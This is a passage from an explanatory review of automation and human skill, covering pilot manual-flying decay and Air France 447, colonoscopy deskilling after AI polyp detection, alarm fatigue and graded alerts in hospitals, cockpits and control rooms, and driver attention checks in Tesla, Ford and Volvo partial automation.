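These comparisons don't prove that practice caused the difference, since better pilots may choose to practise more. Comparing fleets reduces this problem, because the route largely determines how many landings a pilot makes. But long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in age, seniority, aircraft and fatigue. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommended extra training for long-haul crews, or schedules that mix long and short flights. An airline could test whether mixed schedules work by assigning them to randomly chosen crews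 and comparing those crews with the rest.

Researchers can also assign the practice themselves. In 2014, Kluge and Frank compared practice, testing and mental rehearsal as refreshers for a simulated process-control task. Dietrich Manzey and others reported in 2008 that people in their laboratory lost some skill after working with the highest level of automation. But such experiments test newly learned skills, which may fade faster than those a pilot has used for 20 years.

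The pilot studies show that pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely, but none establishes how much practice is enough. They don't show, for example, whether one manual approach a month would keep pilots nearly as precise as one a week. Navigation and diagnosis seem to need more frequent practice than handling the controls.

### Air France 447

A crew may have little time to use a neglected skill, as in the loss of Air France flight 447 in June 2009. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night when ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot who took over pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the airspeed readings had been wrong for only about the first minute.

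The crew had to diagnose the fault while flying by hand. An airliner handles differently in thin air, and when the airspeed readings failed, the flight computers also dropped the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The French investigators found that the copilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Switching off the autopilot on a quiet approach, at low altitude and with every instrument working, would not have given them that practice.

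Casner's simulator test gives some idea of how other crews would cope. In it, 15 of 16 experienced pilots followed a false airspeed reading as far as a stall warning, so the first mistake is clearly not peculiar to one crew. Most of the 16 then responded properly to the first warning by lowering the nose, though only 5 added thrust. The test differed from the accident in that it used a different aircraft and a copilot who had been told not to help.

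### Whether pilots get the practice

In a 2017 alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeated its 2013 advice that airlines let pilots fly manually when workload is low. In 2022 it published broader guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, which covers manual flying as well as the use and monitoring of automation. These documents are advisory, but a separate training rule, which airlines have had to follow since 2019, requires simulator practice in recovering from full stalls and in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, which the crew of flight 447 failed to do.

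It is hard to tell how far pilots follow the advice. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough, because a pilot who follows the flight director does not have to scan the instruments and work out what to do. Such practice would help even less with navigation, which none of the pilots practised without the computer.

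Manual practice on real flights can also be risky. The pilots in Casner's simulator missed more assigned speeds and altitudes during arrivals when they flew by hand, though not significantly more. Airlines can limit the danger by allowing practice only in good weather and light traffic, but practice in those conditions is less like an emergency.

Even practising failures may not help much if pilots practise only familiar ones. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others in any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few standard failures. In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Casner and others tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures. The pilots responded well when the events occurred as they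 had in training, but less reliably when the events came as a surprise.

Simulators are better than real flights for practising how to handle surprises, because they can present failures that nobody would create in the air. Casner and colleagues also thought that cheaper computer-based simulators might maintain cognitive skills.

### Polyp detection before and after AI

In medicine, the best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers. AI systems now mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination, but the doctor still searches too, so the degree of automation is lower than with an autopilot.

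Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the AI was on for some days and off for others as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared the doctors' unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction (795 patients) with those in the three months after it (648 patients). They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction.

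The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction, but in only 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, so the doctors may mainly have been missing less serious growths.

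### Other explanations for the drop

The clinics were also busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which made room for patients from the clinics' waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had no effect on them.

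The second group of patients was also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients aged 60 or over. Johan Hulleman, who researches reliance on AI, told Michigan Public (2025) that such differences might explain part of the drop. The study's adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from older ones, so it could have missed some of the effect. But the second group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection.

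The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Detection with the AI on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before the AI was introduced, though not significantly. AI usually raises detection, so something may have lowered it in all examinations during the second period. The cause could have been the patients, the workload, or the AI itself, if doctors searched less carefully even while using it.

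Osmani and Hulleman doubted that doctors could lose, in just three months, a skill built up over more than 25 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors used to AI might become less motivated and less focused when working without it. A designer or hospital would treat a loss of attention differently from a loss of skill, because a doctor who still knows how to find polyps but no longer looks as hard may need a reminder more than practice.

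If the AI did cause the drop, periodic manual operation may not be enough to maintain skill. These doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, far more manual work than any airline is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection still fell.

### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The study measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

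| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian study, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian study, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI significantly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection differed significantly between the first and last periods. The apparent lasting gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

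The result for the experienced doctors is more informative. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with an adjusted figure of 0.69 in the Polish study. The Norwegian study is therefore fairly good evidence against a lasting drop of that size in the detection of larger polyps, but it would not have detected a loss confined to smaller ones.

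Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of attention that ends when doctors stop using AI would fit both results.

It fits less well with results from a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), compared 4,712 matched patients and found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. These doctors also alternated between aided and unaided work. But ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a modest loss.

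There is less evidence on people who learn with the machine from the beginning, the generation Bainbridge worried about. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that including AI in doctors' early training improved the quality of their later colonoscopies, but the study had only six doctors. All the less experienced doctors in Norway had already done at least 100 colonoscopies when the study there began.

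### The price of working without AI

As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have compared doctors who have planned AI-free sessions with doctors who use AI all the time. Professional guidance does not recommend such sessions. The European endoscopy society's recommendations, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, include training doctors not to rely exclusively on AI and monitoring their detection rates before, during and after its introduction. Monitoring would show whether doctors have a problem working without AI only if the clinic analyzed their unaided examinations separately, and a clinic that always uses AI has no such examinations.

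Doctors would also miss more adenomas in AI-free sessions. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on the introduction of AI at randomly chosen US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that got AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites that did not, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two changes. This comparison avoids a problem that Budzyń and colleagues raised about many earlier trials, in which the same doctors worked both with and without AI. If AI had made those doctors worse at unaided work, the trials would have exaggerated its benefit.

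As a rough calculation, suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and schedules 200 of them without AI to preserve its doctors' skill. If detection is 4.9 points lower without AI, the doctors would find adenomas in about 10 fewer patients than with it. Suppose also that these sessions completely prevented a 6-point drop in unaided detection, which is generous, since the Polish doctors' AI-free days did not. The sessions would make up for those 10 patients only if the AI were unavailable for more than 160 of the other 800 colonoscopies, or about one in five, and few clinics would keep a system that unreliable.

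The sessions would be more useful if doctors who kept in practice also searched more carefully with the AI on. If AI made doctors worse at finding the growths that matter most, the sessions would also have a smaller downside. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, raises that possibility. The centre's doctors found large adenomas significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, but the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the matching missed. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the much larger US study found no significant difference in cancer detection.

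The same calculation gives a different result for an airline, because pilots can practise in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody. The stakes are also high, since everyone on board may die if the automation fails and the crew cannot fly by hand.

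## Graded alarms in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms

People in the experiments on graded alarms used them for an hour or so. Nurses, pilots and plant operators work with them for years, so alarm fatigue has much longer to develop.

### Alarms at the bedside

Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, counted patient-monitor alarms in four Berlin units over 113 days. The monitors gave a red alarm for a possibly life-threatening event and a yellow one for a reading outside its limits. The two ordinary units averaged about 123 alarms per bed per day, 11 red and 108 yellow. Most of the rest were technical, such as a loose electrode. The two makeshift COVID-19 units averaged 142 and 157. At 123 per bed, a 20-bed unit would have nearly 2,500 alarms a day, not counting those from ventilators, which the study excluded.

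Most hospital alarms need no action. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) report that less than 23% of alarms in intensive care do. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms were actionable, compared with 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

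Better sensors would have removed only some of the needless alarms. In intensive care, 76% of alarms correctly reflected the patient's condition, so most of the needless ones were accurate but unimportant. On the ward, only 39% of alarms were accurate.

The same study timed how long nurses took to check on a patient when an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The table gives the modelled response times in minutes.

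| Needless alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

This is the pattern we would expect from alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse who has just seen that a wriggling baby is fine also has good reason not to hurry back.

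A larger study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), again found that less than 1% of ward alarms were actionable. Nurses seem to sort alarms by how serious they are. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, they responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others. Responses also slowed by 15% with each hour of the shift.

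Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, provide some of the best field evidence that staff can still respond quickly to the most severe alarms when alarms are frequent. They analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months, about 86% of them technical. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the next level in 132 seconds. They estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds to the median for the next level.

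However, staff had to confirm the most severe alarms by hand at the bedside, while lower-level alarms stopped by themselves if the reading recovered. Staff therefore had a reason to wait before responding to lower-level alarms, whatever they thought of the grades. They could also confirm an alarm without helping the patient.

It may often be sensible for staff to wait before responding to a yellow alarm. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a US newborn unit where 94% of oxygen alarms were yellow, and two-thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them.

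### Drug alerts and the hard stop

Hospital software also warns doctors when they order a drug that may interact with another the patient is taking. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two US academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. Only one displayed the alerts in tiers by severity.

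| Alerts that doctors complied with | Tiered | Not tiered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The moderate tier is a better test of grading than the most severe tier, where compliance was 100% but a "hard stop" kept doctors from simply clicking past the alert. Compliance in the moderate tier was nearly three times as high with graded alerts as without. But the study compared two hospitals, whose doctors and patients may have differed in other ways.

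Later results suggest that labelling an alert as severe does little by itself to make clinicians follow it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. They usually had good reason. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced half of the alerts, and the software ignored relevant facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes another study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts.

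Override rates can exaggerate how often clinicians ignore alerts, though. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended.

These studies suggest that doctors stop treating the top tier as special if it contains many alerts that do not matter. None of them followed one hospital's tiers as alerts multiplied, so they cannot show that doctors respond less to a tier as it grows. Hospitals have no common standard for which alerts belong in the top tier. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus even on how many levels there should be.

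### Removing alarms instead of grading them

Hospitals can also stop monitoring some patients, widen the limits that set off an alarm, or delay the alarm to see whether the reading recovers. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated the reduction in three common alarms from wider limits and a 10-second delay.

| Alarm and change of limit | Wider limit | 10-second delay | Both |
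|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen saturation, 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low systolic blood pressure, 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heartbeat, 40 to 35 beats per minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

Together, the two changes can prevent alarms that neither would prevent alone. For example, if a heart rate stays below 40 for 20 seconds but drops below 35 for only 3 seconds, it sets off an alarm under either change alone, but not under both. The study describes these figures as hypothetical maximums because its data did not show how far each reading would have kept falling.

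Delaying alarms could greatly reduce their number because so many are brief. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. But a delay also holds back every real alarm. One ward system described in *From perception to response* waited 14 minutes before sending an alert, which would be far too long for a patient who had stopped breathing. It produced a median of only 4.5 alerts per patient per day, but 90% of its alerts were still technical.

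*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* tested whether staff in a children's hospital could reduce alarms one patient at a time. In four of eight wards, chosen at random, staff discussed the patients with the most alarms at a daily meeting. The most common change they agreed on was to stop monitoring the patient. Alarms fell by 97 more per day for patients they discussed than for those they did not, and no emergencies were attributed to the changes. The total for the wards did not fall, because staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day and new patients with many alarms kept arriving. The researchers advised hospitals to change default alarm limits and delays first.

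Most other evidence comes from comparisons of a unit before and after a set of changes. Stirner, Rester and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses*, reviewed 17 studies. Only one was a randomised trial, and 11 combined several measures. One popular package includes communication, fresh electrodes, individual limits and staff training. If alarms fall afterwards, nobody can tell which part worked, or whether the unit had calmer patients. Alarms rose in three studies. Twelve reported less alarm fatigue, but few of the improvements were statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Gul, Intepeler and Bektas pooled seven studies and found no significant effect on nurses' alarm fatigue.

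### Fewer alarms and better care

The evidence that hospitals can reduce alarms is therefore much better than the evidence that nurses then respond faster. Wider limits, delays and less monitoring remove alarms almost by definition. The Swedish results on speed favour grading, but they are only observational. One before-and-after study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, reported that effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% of alarms after nurses received a manual.

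The evidence is weakest on patient outcomes. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found that studies of alarm management rarely measured them. Some direct evidence supports monitoring patients less. Physician's Weekly reports on a randomised trial in which occasional oxygen checks were a safe alternative to continuous monitoring for infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, once their condition had stabilised.

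*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on where to set alarm limits, although the trial was designed to test continuous monitoring. All 798 surgical patients in the analysis wore a monitor, and two wards alternated between two arrangements about every four weeks. In one, nurses could see the readings and got an alert if, for example, oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Unanswered alerts went to other nurses and then to the unit manager, so this was a staged alarm. In the other arrangement, the readings were hidden and only extreme values, such as a saturation below 80%, set off an alert.

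When nurses could see the readings and got alerts at 90%, patients spent a median of 71 minutes below that level over two days, compared with 104 minutes under the other arrangement. Deaths (4 against 7), transfers to intensive care (21 against 31) and emergency calls (33 against 44) were also lower, but not significantly, and the trial was too small to show whether these differences were due to chance. It also cannot separate the effect of the alert limits from that of seeing the readings. Still, it suggests that widening alarm limits to interrupt nurses less often may leave some patients short of oxygen for longer.

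Combining signals might avoid this trade-off. A slightly low oxygen reading is more worrying if the patient is also breathing fast. In *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications*, an automatic alert prompted nurses to calculate a score from several vital signs. Three months after surgery, 39.1% of patients monitored this way had a new disability, compared with 43.7% of those with standard monitoring. But the trial stopped early because of COVID-19, and all the patients monitored with the alerts came from one hospital, so the difference is not good evidence of a benefit.

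### Filters that learn from past alarms

Machine learning can combine many more signals than a nurse can. Li, Yue and Nie (2024) concluded from a review that intelligent systems reduce alarms, but by an uncertain amount. Ferreira and colleagues wanted prospective tests of how these systems affect nurses and patients before hospitals adopted them widely.

Training a filter to recognize which alarms matter requires examples labelled as actionable or not, but Klopfenstein and colleagues found no public dataset with such labels. They wrote rules to label alarms automatically from patient records. An alarm counts as actionable if staff changed the patient's medication or breathing support within a set time.

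This method could label millions of alarms, but if exhausted nurses ignored an alarm they should have answered, the rules would label it nonactionable. A filter trained on those labels could then learn to suppress similar alarms. Bonafide's team avoided this by having reviewers watch the videos and count alarms that should have led to action, which is far too slow for millions of alarms.

Researchers have begun to judge these systems by how many alarms they cause as well as how many emergencies they predict. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) allowed its model the same number of alarms per bed per day as existing warning scores, then compared how many of the readings before a cardiac arrest each one flagged. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it uses past records, so it cannot show how nurses would respond.

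### Warnings, cautions and advisories

Airliner cockpits sort alerts by how soon the crew must respond. Under US certification rules, a warning requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution also requires the crew to notice immediately, but the response can come later. An advisory requires the crew to be aware and may require a later response. Warnings are red and cautions amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses.

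On a typical Boeing airliner, an engine fire sets off a bell, turns on a red warning light in front of each pilot and brings up a red message identifying the engine. One pilot keeps flying while the other works through a checklist, which includes closing the throttle, cutting off the fuel and pulling the fire handle. If a hydraulic pump fails, the pilots get an amber message and open the checklist for that failure once the aircraft is under control.

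The rules also limit what each category can include. A manufacturer cannot classify a failed reading light as a warning, because nobody needs to act on it immediately. Designers must prevent unnecessary alerts and limit other uses of red and amber in the cockpit. Many aircraft also suppress less urgent alerts at high speed during take-off, when a distraction could lead a pilot to abort unnecessarily.

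A yellow hospital alarm means only that a reading is outside its limits. The right response may be to give oxygen, move a sensor or do nothing.

### A traffic advisory, then a command

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, gives alarms in stages, each with a set response. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. About 20 to 48 seconds before that point, depending on altitude, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but they are not supposed to manoeuvre yet.

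If the danger continues, TCAS issues a command such as "Climb, climb" about 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest and displays the vertical speed to fly. The pilots should begin to respond within five seconds. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their commands so that one aircraft does not climb into the other. TCAS can strengthen or reverse the command if necessary, and announces "Clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

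A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed why the response to an alarm has to be settled in advance. A controller told one crew to descend, and they kept descending despite a subsequent TCAS alert to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, in line with its own TCAS alert, and 71 people died. International rules were unclear about which instruction took priority, and regulators later made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS.

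Training and clear rules do not guarantee compliance. Kuchar and Drumm reported in 2007 that, in radar data from the Boston area, only 13% of pilots' responses were as prompt and strong as assumed in the design of TCAS. In 24% of cases the pilots went the opposite way, some probably because they could see the other aircraft and judged the command unnecessary.

Judging from these systems, having a few categories, with strict rules for which alerts qualify and a practised response, may matter more than grading itself. The "very severe" drug alerts had a grade but no such rule, and doctors overrode most of them. But nobody has tested these features separately in a field experiment. Pilots also have an easier job than nurses in one respect, because they look after one aircraft and most of its alerts concern machinery that behaves predictably.

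### When every alarm is true

In a power station or refinery, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms that are all correct. Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and Wunderlich and colleagues use the same threshold for intensive care. More than 100 alarms went off early in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind.

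Grading alarms helps little if too many have the same grade. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes. Investigators found that 87% of the plant's alarms had high priority. Later industry guidance recommended about 5%.

Even well-chosen grades rank each alarm separately, but operators facing many alarms at once need to know which fault caused them. Plants therefore use rules that suppress some alarms.

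| Suppression rule | Example | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| By plant state | No low-flow alarm while a pump is off | A pump that stopped by mistake |
| By cause | After a shutdown, highlight the first alarm and hide its expected consequences | A second fault with similar effects |
| By severity | A "very high" level alarm replaces the "high" one | How quickly the level rose |
| By the operator, for a limited time | Silence an alarm from a faulty sensor | A real change in that reading |

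Designers can reduce these risks by adding a separate alarm for a pump that stops without a command, or by keeping the hidden alarms in a list that operators can open. But operators have little time to read that list during an alarm flood, so they have to trust that the rules have hidden the right alarms.

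## Attention checks in partially automated cars

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises. It has alarms that warn drivers when they seem inattentive, whereas alarms in hospitals and control rooms warn people about a patient or a plant. Tesla's 2023 recall alone covered about two million US cars with such an attention check, so partially automated cars are probably the largest field test of these checks so far. The test is not controlled, because nobody has randomly assigned owners to drive without the check.

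### What the sensors observe

Since a car cannot observe attention directly, carmakers measure what the driver's hands, head or eyes are doing.

| Sensor | What it measures | An inattentive driver who passes | An attentive driver who fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Nudges the wheel while reading a phone | Holds the wheel still on a straight road |
| Touch | Contact with the wheel | Rests a hand on it while watching a passenger | Watches the road with both hands in their lap |
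| Head position | Which way the face points | Faces forward but looks down | Turns to check a blind spot |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | Stares at the road while daydreaming | Wears glasses that hide their eyes from the camera |

Gaze is the closest proxy for attention, because a driver who never looks at the road cannot see a hazard on it. But a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it. In Casner's research, airline pilots' minds sometimes wandered while the automation flew the plane, and a camera aimed at their eyes might well not have detected it.

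A camera can also misjudge what a driver is looking at. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Fords in hands-free mode. In one, in Philadelphia, the car's camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that she was probably using a phone, which she seems to have held at the top of the steering wheel. The system could not distinguish between a driver looking at a phone in that position and one looking at the road.

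### From first reminder to lockout

Most attention checks are also alarms that escalate in stages, starting mildly to avoid annoying or startling the driver. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded the following sequence in 2020 Tesla Model 3 cars, which at the time relied on a torque sensor.

| Stage | What happens | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey hands on a wheel, a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | About 15 seconds |
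| 2 | The hands turn red, the light flashes faster, one short tone sounds | About 10 seconds |
| 3 | Two short tones | Leads quickly into stage 4 |
| 4 | Large red hands and a continuous tone; the car slows down | Until the driver takes over |

After stage 4, the driver could not use the automatic steering for the rest of the trip. This lockout works partly as a penalty. Regular users of such systems find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike being locked out.

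Ford's hands-free mode starts warning drivers after they have looked away from the road for 5 seconds. It shows a visual warning and sounds a chime, but delays the chime by 3 seconds if the driver is looking at the instrument display. The car then adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and after that brakes to about 6 miles per hour or to a stop.

### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation adapted to the Tesla sequence. After an hour and a half of training, each person had a car for a month, and cameras recorded their hands, eyes and activities.

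The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings. About 98% of these ended at the first stage, after an average of 3 seconds. Another 72 went further, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts.

| Week | First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Average length of first-stage warnings | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
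| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 3.5 seconds | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 3.0 seconds | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 3.0 seconds | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 3.1 seconds | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, first-stage warnings became 26% more frequent and escalated warnings 64% less frequent. Both changes were statistically significant.

Drivers also became less engaged in driving around the time of a warning. The researchers coded behaviour from 10 seconds before each warning to 10 seconds after it. For first-stage warnings, the share of that time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, each rose by 9 points.

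The warnings did little to return drivers' eyes to the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage warning, 56% during it and 74% just after. The drop was mostly because drivers looked at the car's central display, where the warning appeared. Drivers spent 26% of the time before the warning and 23% of the time after it on activities unrelated to driving, so most people who were eating or holding a phone apparently carried on. In more than a third of cases, drivers took both hands off the wheel within 10 seconds after the warning ended. They did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

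### What the drivers had learned

One reading is that drivers learned to trigger the sensor. IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), said that if people are trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. Drivers stopped at least two-thirds of the warnings by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, and another 14% by turning a dial on it, all of which they could do without looking up.

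The other reading is that the check reduced the longest lapses. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, and even the driver with 12 lockouts responded faster as the month went on. Mueller and colleagues concluded that escalating warnings change behaviour immediately and over time.

The fall in escalations supports the second reading less than it seems to, because many warnings went to drivers who were already holding the wheel. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of about half of the first-stage warnings, and at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the researchers could see their hands. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from drivers learning how hard to turn the wheel.

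Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of warnings in the first week and 43% in the fourth. Applying these percentages to the first-stage rates gives a rough estimate that warnings to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while warnings to drivers with no hands on it rose from about 52 to 189. Drivers had learned to avoid needless warnings while holding the wheel, but they were also letting go of it much more often, at least for long enough to trigger a warning.

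Both readings can be true, because a driver who looks up every 20 seconds only to silence a warning is safer than one who sleeps through it. But the study had no drivers using Autopilot without warnings, so it cannot show how much further drivers' attention would have drifted without them. It also covered only the seconds around warnings, and the researchers could not see where drivers were looking in about a third of the first-stage cases.

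Mueller and colleagues suggest that the sequence might work better if it started earlier and moved faster for drivers who repeatedly triggered it. The check would then be a small adaptive system that responds to the driver's recent record.

### Distraction in the Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), from the same two institutions, studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for a month. The car's Pilot Assist system also used a torque sensor to check for hands on the wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers used their hands for something other than holding the wheel, such as a phone, food, grooming or the car's own controls.

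Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first update made the automatic steering available more continuously. The second made the hands-on-wheel warning more urgent, with a symbol that changed from amber to red and tones that grew more insistent.

| Share of time distracted | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
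|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After the first update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The often-quoted finding that drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time applies only to the last group. Drivers in the other two groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, then more distracted in the second half of the month. This looks like complacency developing with experience, but in those two weeks the first group used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total and the second for about 36 minutes. Only the second group's overall increase was statistically significant.

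The group with the strongest warnings was the most distracted, but Reagan and colleagues could not attribute the differences between groups to the software. They had recruited that group by its weekly motorway mileage, and its training had emphasised the system's benefits more than its limits. Those drivers also used Pilot Assist far more than the others, for about 26 hours in total.

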